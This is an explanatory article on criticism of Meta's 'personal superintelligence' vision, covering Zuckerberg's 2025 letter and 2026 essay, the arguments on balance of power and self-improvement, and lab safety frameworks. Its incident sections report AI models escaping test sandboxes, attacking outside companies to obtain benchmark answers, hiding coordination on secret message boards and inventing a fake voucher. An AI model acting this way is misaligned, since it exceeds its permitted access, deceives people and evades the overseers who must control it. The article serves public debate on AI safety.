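# Criticism of Meta's "personal superintelligence" vision

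## What Meta means by "personal superintelligence"

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses "personal superintelligence" to mean a highly capable AI agent that serves one person's goals. An agent carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set out the idea in a letter of about 600 words in July 2025 and defended it in an essay of about 6,500 words in August 2026. AI safety researchers and commentators have criticised both. Some object that Zuckerberg avoids discussing the risk of people losing control of superintelligence. Others object that his plan extends a business built on attention and advertising.

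Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability in every cognitive domain. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, noted that the word has no agreed formal definition but typically refers to something well beyond artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level across a wide range of work. Zuckerberg defined it just as broadly in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held the day the letter came out, when he told investors that the company means AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". Critics dispute whether Meta keeps to that definition.

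### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta reorganised its AI work around this goal in mid-2025, after its Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception in April. Zuckerberg asked for advice from Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a startup that labels data for training AI models. According to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), Wang replied with a long memo recommending a small team of very strong researchers and a willingness to start from scratch. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, in charge of products and applied research. The organisation took in Meta's existing AI teams and added a new lab to build the next generation of models. In his internal memo, which Goldman obtained, Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had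 joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and already wrote of "personal superintelligence for everyone".

### The 2025 letter

Zuckerberg published the letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025. He opened by writing that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He gave no example or measurement. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next.

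Most of the letter is about what superintelligence should be for. Zuckerberg wrote that 200 years ago 90% of people were farmers who grew food to survive, and that technology has steadily freed humanity to spend more time on creativity, culture and relationships. He expected superintelligence to speed up that progress, but thought people's lives would be affected more by everyone having a personal superintelligence that helps them reach their goals, make what they want to see in the world, be better friends and become the people they aspire to be.

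Such a system would have to know its user deeply, and hardware would help it do so. Zuckerberg predicted that glasses would become people's primary computing devices because they can see and hear what the wearer does and interact with them all day. That afternoon, he told investors that AI glasses would be the main way Meta would bring superintelligence into daily life. He also expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting".

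Zuckerberg contrasted this with the aims of unnamed "others in the industry". He wrote that they want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He said the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence becomes a tool of personal empowerment or a force that replaces large parts of society.

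The 2025 letter discusses safety in two sentences. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about mitigating them and careful about what it chose to open source. He did not specify the concerns. The letter does not mention loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, or alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

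The remark about open source drew more attention at the time, because Meta had built much of its reputation in AI on releasing its Llama models. These models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Zuckerberg calls them open source, though many people argue that Llama falls short of the strict definition. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted the new caution with a 2024 post in which Zuckerberg had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", and suggested that Meta might be preparing to scale back its releases. The change was less abrupt than it looked, because Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe.

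### The 2026 essay

A year later, Meta began to promote the vision in public. On 23 July 2026, Zuckerberg posted a video advertisement with the slogan "The future is for everyone". It was part of a wider campaign that Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) contrasts with the alarm of some rival companies. On 28 July, he published an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) shows that the piece already contained the three principles of Meta's longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which came out on 10 August.

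The first principle is that prosperity comes from empowering individuals. Zuckerberg argues that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone, citing the Wright brothers, bicycle-shop owners who believed people could fly. He adds that people disagree about what makes a good life and that no expert or machine can decide this for them. He concludes that each person should direct their own superintelligence.

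Zuckerberg's second principle is that the primary purpose of superintelligence should be invention, not automation. He argues that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the useful things a superintelligence could invent for that person. Since computing power will always be finite, he reasons that it makes sense to use it for invention if inventing new things is worth more than automating existing jobs. He predicts that this will lead to more employment over time.

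The remaining principle is that safety rests on a balance of power, in which agents that belong to many people with competing interests will check one another, much as institutions do in a democracy. Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were raising.

The 2026 essay also describes the agent in more detail. The agent would work around the clock on its user's relationships, health, career, finances and household. Zuckerberg's own agent monitors his sleep, comments on his training, plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients. Other passages describe a tutor with "a PhD in every subject" and tools that would let a handful of people run a large company.

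Meta launched an agent of this kind, called Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. The app had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to figures that Witman cites. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), an interview about the more powerful model that Meta released on 12 October, Zuckerberg said that the company trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents". Meta therefore puts particular effort into images and video, because people's everyday requests depend on them heavily. Zuckerberg's favourite test is martial arts. Cameras in his gym record him, and the agent has to process the video and advise him within the one-minute break between rounds.

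### Alignment as service to the user

The definition of alignment given above does not specify whose intentions count. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg says they should be the individual user's. He writes that most labs treat alignment as a defensive measure for enforcing a central set of values. As an example, he says an unnamed leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the ground that standardised testing was unethical. Meta instead wants agents to "share a person's goals and values, not our company's".

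Zuckerberg does allow for "important legal and safety boundaries", so an agent would not do everything its user asked. The essay does not specify those boundaries or what an agent should do when its user's goals harm someone else. He also gives a commercial reason for the definition. People will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent they suspect of working against their interests, so a company that wants billions of users has to solve this problem first.

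### What Meta promised

The essay contains both promises about Meta's own conduct and proposals for the whole industry. Meta promises free versions for billions of people. Those who want more computing power would buy it in a continuous auction, which Zuckerberg says will guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to what people collectively value most.

Meta promises a "fully private mode" in which neither Meta nor any other provider could see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. Zuckerberg compares this to the encryption of WhatsApp messages. The mode would be a large change for Meta. Axios reported in August 2026 that the policies for Meta AI, the company's existing assistant, let Meta train its systems on nearly every interaction, although Meta had recently added an incognito mode.

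Zuckerberg also announced that Meta would resume releasing some open-weight models, though he did not promise to release every model. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a lightweight open-weight model that can run on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes its licence as permissive. Meta promised a far larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. It was released on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time.

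The governance promise is that the independent directors on Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg, who controls the company, wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He encouraged other labs to adopt similar structures.

Zuckerberg's main proposal for the industry is that the labs with the most capable models give the US government intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, and lend it engineers. Officials could then find and fix weaknesses in critical computer systems before the finished model is released to the public. He prefers this to a fixed review period after training because he believes that delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign competitors move ahead. He accepts that a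 longer delay may be safer when American labs have a comfortable lead.

### How the position changed

The letter and the essay differ most on safety. A critic who complained in 2025 that Zuckerberg had almost nothing to say about safety was right about the letter, but the complaint does not fit the essay, which has separate passages on cyberattacks, biological weapons, government tyranny and human control of AI. Most objections to the essay concern whether its argument works. Criticism from the two years therefore addresses different documents, even where the critics use similar words.

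Zuckerberg's criticism of his rivals also changed. In 2025 he faulted them for wanting to automate all valuable work. In 2026 he repeated that charge and added a more serious one, that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He had been cautious about open release in the letter, but now presented it as part of his answer to that danger.

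The essay treats self-improvement, previously a sign of progress, as a problem. Zuckerberg writes that a lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind, but that a system that improved itself quickly enough could come to outweigh all other systems combined. He wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while reserving the "significant majority" of it for goals that people set. Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* reports that Zuckerberg has since said Meta puts services for users ahead of recursive self-improvement, works with outside evaluators and had delayed Muse for additional safety checks.

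Wang went further on 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Wang wrote on X that "Superintelligence is arriving". He expected models to become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his comments alarmed commentators on the American left and right. Wang replied that he had meant the path was not inevitable, and cited the delay to Muse and Zuckerberg's position on computing power as evidence that companies could choose a different one.

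## Objections to the reasoning in Zuckerberg's letter and essay

### The charge of emptiness

Early critics of the 2025 letter complained that it barely made an argument. In *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, Karpf (2025) wrote that Zuckerberg had taken 616 words "to say almost nothing at all". Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, found no critical insight in the letter and called "superintelligence" a rebrand of "artificial general intelligence", a term that looked dated after a decade of hype. The two terms are usually defined differently, but very little in the letter depends on the difference.

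*Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, an article in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, argues that superintelligence, taken literally, could automate all labour and greatly speed up science. Other AI executives so talk about curing cancer, colonising Mars or building Dyson spheres (structures that would surround a star to collect its energy), while Zuckerberg "offers us smart glasses". The article concludes that he either does not believe in superintelligence or does not understand it. It cites his record, including a 2014 conversation in which he told Elon Musk that talk of its dangers made little sense because neural networks were still a long way from it.

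That remark is weak evidence, because someone can understand an idea and still think it is far off. The joke about glasses is also a little unfair, since Zuckerberg presented them only as the means of using superintelligence. But he failed to defend his ranking of a personal helper above all the abundance AI might produce.

Max Kesin, who works on machine learning at Meta, told Transformer that Zuckerberg is "more interesting/thoughtful internally". Others suggested that Zuckerberg understood the possibilities and was playing them down to reassure investors. Transformer doubted this explanation because he had been just as vague on podcasts with people who took the subject seriously. Outsiders cannot check Kesin's account. If it is right, the letter is a poor guide to what Meta's leadership thinks, but that does not make the letter's reasoning any better.

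In *AI #127*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the vision made sense only for what he called "Insufficiently Advanced AI", a system too weak to automate most work or escape human control. Neil Chilson, who writes on technology policy, defended Zuckerberg in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Chilson found the vision exciting because Zuckerberg knows that users, rather than Meta, will do the most interesting things with the technology. Mowshowitz answered that a real superintelligence would do those things itself. Their underlying disagreement is about whether superintelligence would remain a tool, and Zuckerberg simply assumes in the letter that it would.

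Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to the contrast Zuckerberg drew between Meta and rivals seeking to automate work. In posts that Futurism quotes, Adler argued that Meta's aims would not determine whether work is automated. If everyone gets a superintelligence, business owners will too, and "they will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". He added that Meta could forbid this only with extremely restrictive rules, and would then lose out to providers without them. AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion* makes the same point about automation and also raises the question of whether anyone will be able to direct superintelligence at all.

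Zuckerberg argues in the 2026 essay that scarce computing power will go to invention, which partly answers Adler. This is a claim about prices that Meta's planned auction would test. A firm would bid whenever it expected to save more in wages than the computing power cost, whatever Meta preferred. Enough demand for invention could raise the price and make some automation unprofitable, but Zuckerberg doesn't estimate what either use is worth to bidders. He also concedes that workers face a much harder transition if the labs that focus on automating knowledge work take the lead. Adler's argument doesn't establish how many jobs would go, but it does show that Meta cannot control the number by giving the technology away with a different purpose in mind.

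In 2026, some reviewers again criticized Zuckerberg's writing as empty. TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* described the essay as lacking substance, and Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". But the essay does contain an argument about safety.

### The argument from balance of power

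PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay. Put in order, the argument that Meta published runs as follows:

1. People hold conflicting values, so no single system could be benevolent to everyone.
2. If many people have superintelligent agents, the agents will check one another.
3. People will adopt only agents they can trust, so once billions of people use and scrutinise them, labs will have solved alignment with individual users.
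4. Distributing agents widely therefore keeps people safe, and the great danger is that one person, company, government or AI comes to outweigh the rest.

The claim about values is sound but limited. People disagree about religion and how to raise children, and a system that enforced one set of answers would fail those who hold another. But preventing loss of control requires much less agreement. People with opposed politics can all want a system that does not deceive them, will not help anyone commit mass murder and lets people switch it off. Zuckerberg himself relies on some common requirements when he keeps legal and safety boundaries on every agent. He also leaves out arrangements between his two extremes, such as several labs competing under shared safety rules.

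Casey Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Meta's rival Anthropic, argued in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg tries to turn AI safety into a question about the distribution of power, when the more urgent question is whether people can control the systems at all. Zuckerberg's essay came out days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

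Newton nevertheless grants that concentrated AI power "really is terrifying", and Zuckerberg's case is strongest here. A government or company with the only superintelligence could dominate everyone else. Successful alignment might make that worse, because the system would faithfully serve whoever owned it. The hardware trend adds to the worry. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes AI moving into ever larger data centres and asks whether the companies that own them or the AI itself would rule them. Anyone who wants to restrict access for safety's sake has to say who would hold the restricted systems and who would oversee the holders.

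This supports distributing superintelligence to the extent that owners can control their systems. If they can, it matters enormously who the owners are, and having many of them is a protection. Otherwise, more owners would mean more systems that nobody controls.

### The lawyer, the hacker and the pandemic

Zuckerberg supports the idea of mutual checks with thought experiments. In one, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is now. Courts suit his argument unusually well, because both sides face the same judge under the same rules and a higher court can reverse a bad decision. Even there, the lawyers might be unequal, because in Meta's planned auction a corporation could buy far more computing time for its lawyer than a tenant would get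 on the free version.

Zuckerberg's other main example is cybersecurity. He writes that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had the same capability, defenders would use it to secure every system. In a September interview that the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 published as *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he said that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned to open models after a recent intrusion because it could not get access to certain closed ones.

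The case shows that restrictions can hurt defenders, but not that defenders usually win, since an attacker needs to find only one weakness and a defender has to close them all. Zuckerberg expects defenders' advantage to become definitive only once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. He also wants defenders to have more computing power than attackers and, in some cases, more advanced models. This aim is sensible, but it relies on defenders having an advantage, whereas the thought experiment relied on everyone having the same capability.

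Biological weapons fit the pattern worst, because if one person's agent designs a pathogen, another person's equally capable agent does not make anyone immune. Newton wrote that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg proposes some measures, including limits on the production and distribution of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments. But he also writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That record comes from a time when few people had the necessary skills. Waiting for examples is reasonable when society can survive the first one and reverse the decision, but Meta could not recall an open-weight model that people had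 already downloaded.

### Adoption as proof of alignment

Mutual checks protect people only if the agents serve their users. Zuckerberg treats mass adoption as proof that they do, writing that once billions of people are using and scrutinising them, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

The conclusion would follow if nobody ever adopted a misaligned agent, but Zuckerberg's reasoning supports only the weaker claim that people avoid agents that look misaligned to them. A user can tell whether an agent booked the right flight, but will find it much harder to judge investment advice from a system that understands finance better than any human. Users also see an agent only in the situations that have arisen so far. If an agent behaved well only while people could shut it down, ordinary use would never reveal this, no matter how many people used it. Adoption may not even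 show that an agent is good for its user, as the history of products designed for engagement suggests.

An agent can also be aligned with its user but unsafe for other people, for example if it helps the user defraud a neighbour. Zuckerberg's theory relies on the neighbour's agent to prevent the fraud, which brings back the problem of unequal computing power.

Another objection is that use of the agents could count as evidence only once billions of people were using them, so the test would come after those people had been exposed to the risk.

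In a post on X in September, Zuckerberg (2026) made a version of the argument that avoids some of these problems. He wrote that labs have a strong incentive to align their models because customers will reject agents that don't do what they ask, and because labs face significant liability for harm. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) and *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) both present this as a case for leaving safety to the market. This version requires only that the incentives push in the right direction, and they do for faults that customers notice. They work much less well for a fault that first appears in a catastrophe, when the damages could exceed anything a company could pay.

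In the same post, Zuckerberg also undercuts the inference from adoption by citing Meta's use of outside evaluators and the delay to Muse. Both are ways of finding faults that the public might miss or discover too late.

### Access to a system and power over it

Ben Goertzel, who already favours decentralised AI, shares Zuckerberg's stated goal but criticises the essay. He has an interest in the matter, as the Lifeboat Foundation describes him as chief executive of SingularityNET and a founding member of an alliance that promotes a decentralised AI network coordinated through tokens. Shimabukuro, who surveyed responses to the essay with help from the AI model Claude, quotes his reply. Goertzel argues that balancing power among a system's users is different from balancing power over the system. If every agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, people get access but Meta keeps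 the power. "This is home ownership in a company town," he wrote. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* also supports wide distribution but objects that an agent supplied by a giant platform does not give its user control over AI.

Meta's open-weight releases partly address Goertzel's objection. A university or a company with enough hardware can run Muse Spark Open without Meta's continuing permission. Few households could run a model that large, though, so most people would still depend on a provider.

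Open weights also do not make the agents independent of one another. Two agents built on the same model can take opposite sides when their owners are in dispute, but they are far less useful as a check on a fault in the model itself. If training gave the model a tendency to deceive people in certain circumstances, every copy would probably share it, and the copies might fail together.

Zuckerberg writes that several labs whose models have different values would further improve the balance. That variety is essential to guard against a shared fault. But he also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which could make models more alike.

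### A system that improves itself

Zuckerberg himself raises the most difficult case for his theory. He writes that a self-improving system could in principle get at least 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It might then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power.

Suppose the system runs on 1% of the world's computing power, and count that as one unit. After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, the system has 100 units of effective computing power. If it keeps the gain to itself, everyone else still has 99 units, so it holds just over half of the total. If everyone else gets the same gain, they have 9,900 units and the system is back at 1%. The table also includes a case in which two systems, each running on 1% of the world's computing power, make the gain and keep it to themselves.

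| Case | Self-improving systems | Everyone else | Share held by self-improving systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gain | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| One system keeps a 100-fold gain | 100 | 99 | 50.3% |
| Everyone shares the gain | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Two systems keep a 100-fold gain | 200 | 98 | 67.1% |

A system that started with more of the world's computing power would need a smaller advantage. With 10%, a gain of more than ninefold would give it a majority of effective computing power. Effective computing power is only a rough measure of power in the world, but it is the measure Zuckerberg uses.

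The outcome therefore depends on how quickly gains spread. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations within months, which favours the reassuring case. If everyone else had made a tenfold gain by the time the leader reached 100-fold, the leader would hold only about 9%. But a system that made another 100-fold gain before its rivals copied the last one would keep its majority. Rivals would also find it harder to copy a lab that kept its best model to itself, which is the situation Zuckerberg most fears.

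One remedy Zuckerberg considers is for several labs to achieve recursive self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems could check one another. The difficulty, as the last row of the table shows, is that although neither system has a majority, together they have two-thirds, which reduces the share that people direct to one-third. Zuckerberg admits that this remedy requires at least some of the systems to be benevolent and that he sees no clear way to count on that.

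Zuckerberg says that people must direct most of the *intelligence*, but his preferred remedy is to reserve most of the *computing power* for their goals. The two can differ if a lab keeps a large efficiency gain to itself. In the example, people already have 99% of the computing power and still lose their majority of the intelligence. The remedy could work if labs quickly passed each improvement on to the machines that serve users. But labs would need to know that the self-improving system was disclosing everything it had found, and a lab that reserved less computing power for users could improve faster.

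Zuckerberg also claims that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals. The definition does not require this, because engineers could set the goals and have a system improve itself in pursuit of them. Keeping the system to those goals is a large part of what researchers ordinarily mean by alignment. He then argues that an AI directing its own goals is "not inherently harmful" as long as the balance of power favours people. A weak system with strange goals may do little damage, but the case that worries him involves a system strong enough to upset that balance.

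For that case, he proposes that labs monitor the system's objectives and their own ability to control it, and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any indication of harmful behaviour. This works only if the labs can recognise the objectives of a system that may be more capable than they are, and can still change the system once they have recognised them. He does not say what would count as an indication or who would organise the response. In September, he said that each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

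## Meta's safety record beside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

### The incident in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, five days before Zuckerberg's essay came out, Meta confirmed that one of its AI models had broken into another company during a security test. Irregular, an outside firm that measures how well AI models can hack, ran the test for Meta. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said Irregular had set up the test wrongly and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service".

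The statement named neither the model nor the company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters there had been no "sandbox escape", meaning that the model had not broken out of an isolated test environment. The testers had left a way out. That makes the incident less impressive as hacking, but the model still attacked a company that had no part in the test.

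Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Zuckerberg a long list of questions, including what instructions Meta had given the model, whether staff had monitored the test in real time, when Meta noticed the break-in and whether it had told any federal agency. She also asked whether other Meta models had ever got into outside systems. The answers would change how serious the incident looks. If Meta had told the model to stay within the test and it went outside anyway, its training had failed. If the model treated everything it could reach as part of the exercise, most of the fault lies with the people who set it up.

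Blunt Rochester wanted a reply by 7 September. Meta had also promised the public "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to a spokesperson quoted in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It does not appear to have published one by early December. Meanwhile, it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the model that Mann identified.

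### Similar incidents at other labs

Meta's rivals have had similar problems, some of them worse. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) keeps a running list, *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, of cases in which a lab's test turned into a real attack.

The most serious incident involved OpenAI. In July, one of its models used a previously unknown vulnerability it had found to leave its test environment, then spent five days attacking Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the benchmark it was working on. Platformer also reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated on secret message boards and rebuilt them after the company found and deleted the first ones.

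OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the testing firm, Claude did have internet access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again during a test by Irregular. Google had known about the break-ins since July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It said the incidents had not warranted disclosure because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as real.

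Irregular's mistakes do not explain all of the agents' unsanctioned activity. In a test that July, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and found 19 cases in 122 attempts. In the worst case, a member of the public warned that the work of Anthropic's Mythos 5 was malicious, and the model invented a second person to vouch for it.

Critics therefore have little reason to single Meta out for having had an incident, but more reason to complain about how little it has explained. Anthropic published how many runs it had checked and what it had told the model, and OpenAI presented a detailed timeline at a security conference. Meta confirmed its incident once reporters had the story and has added little since. Google's record on disclosure is arguably worse, because it kept quiet for about two months.

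### What the incidents reveal about control

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. When Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Aguirre cited the hacks as an argument against it. In a statement to Chan and Ortutay, he asked what made Meta think that "they — or anyone" could control something exponentially smarter, faster and more capable. He said that Meta's path would end with humans replaced and disempowered. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and steer companies towards tools that people can control.

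The incidents are good evidence of how labs handle today's agents. Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the labs took so long to notice the behaviour and had not been watching in real time. Isolating and monitoring a dangerous test are ordinary engineering tasks, and several of the world's richest companies had failed at them.

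Such failures are also fixable, and they are weaker evidence about products people use every day. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to measure everything it can do. An agent that attacks strangers under those conditions might refuse to do so in a consumer app. Blunt Rochester asked Meta how likely comparable behaviour would be with the normal safeguards in place, which is what a Muse user would need to know.

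Aguirre's inference from today's systems to superintelligence is somewhat persuasive. Isolation has to block every escape method a system can find, and OpenAI's model found a previously unknown weakness. A more capable model would presumably find more. But isolation is only one means of control. Google says Gemini stopped on its own. If training could make that restraint reliable, a system might become far more capable without becoming uncontrollable. These incidents don't show whether the restraint would last in a system able to fake it.

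The incidents weigh more heavily against Zuckerberg's safeguard for self-improving systems, which relies on labs to notice harmful behaviour and respond. In 2026, labs were slow to notice conspicuous misbehaviour by much weaker systems doing tasks that the labs or their testing partners had set.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison quotes, raises a problem for the idea that many separate agents would check one another. OpenAI's agents ran in separate environments but found a way to leave each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. Green argues that personal agents such as Muse, connected by email or WhatsApp, would have the ingredients for a worm, a malicious program that spreads itself from machine to machine. Agents with different owners might then fail together even if nobody had designed them to cooperate.

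### What the leaders have said

Other lab leaders have talked about AI catastrophe for much longer than Zuckerberg. Platformer recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015. He later wrote essays about its benefits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the good AI could do in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), then set out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) how people might lose control of it or an autocrat might use it to seize power.

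Transformer, drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, reports that Facebook missed out on buying DeepMind partly because two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, felt that Zuckerberg did not share their ethical concerns about AI. Google bought the company in 2014.

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay brings Meta closer to its rivals by acknowledging that AI could gain enough control to put humanity in peril. He also challenges those rivals, writing that he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". Anthropic usually answers that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-minded labs at the frontier. That argument holds only if those labs are more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead.

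The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Meta is not on that list, but this may only be because its leaders had offered less reassurance.

### Frameworks and grades

All four labs have published a safety framework that sets out the precautions required for specific dangerous capabilities. These frameworks differ less than the essays by the labs' leaders.

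| Lab | Safety framework | Does it cover loss of control? | Who can stop a release? | EU code of practice | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Partly, through automated AI research | Chief executive has wide authority | Signed | C+ (first) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Partly, through AI self-improvement | Leadership can overrule the safety group | Signed | C |
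| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Yes, under misalignment | Unclear, apart from executives | Signed | C |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Yes, as a named risk | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk; board review announced | Refused | C or lower (fourth) |

The version numbers for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The list predates the latest revisions at Anthropic and Meta, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also have revised their policies since.

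Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the grades for the top three labs. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth among nine companies, and only xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Aguirre's institute publishes the Index and is hardly neutral about advanced AI, but a panel of seven outside experts did the grading. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, before any of the labs had disclosed their test incidents.

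The panel's assessment of existential safety, meaning preparation for risks to humanity as a whole, is the most relevant to the dispute about superintelligence. No company scored above C-. Reviewers counted Meta's rules on loss of control and work at the three leading labs, which Meta trails, among the industry's constructive attempts, but judged them all "entirely inadequate".

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, covers loss of control, so it is inaccurate to say simply that Meta ignores the risk. The framework defines loss of control in roughly the usual way, but adds that people have no feasible way to regain it. It focuses on two ways this could happen. Meta could become unable to judge a system's safety before deployment, perhaps because the system recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or it could become unable to monitor a system in operation.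 Meta assessed the risk of losing control of Muse Spark before launching the model, and included the assessment in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*.

Some of the framework's standards look lenient. Meta gives examples of scores it would accept from a model with certain advanced abilities: at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents. It does not explain why those levels would be safe enough, and says they may change.

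Meta's framework also has a gap for incidents similar to the one in August. It lists losing the ability to contain an AI as an "emerging" risk, and it sets no formal thresholds for such risks because Meta considers existing tests too immature. Its cyberattack rules do have thresholds, but they deal mainly with attacks that would cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. An agent that breaks into one company without being asked to could be covered by neither. Under the framework, Meta would update a model's safety report after a "major incident", so the missing retrospective would be a natural place to explain whether the August incident counted as one.

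### Promises to stop

The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said the companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

According to the revision record in Meta's framework, the instruction for a model at the critical risk level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the instruction at the high level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new wording still forbids deployment until Meta has confirmed that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also made the levels easier to trigger, because a model now has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe rather than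 "uniquely enable" one. But an instruction to stop leaves a company under commercial pressure less room to persuade itself that its safeguards are good enough.

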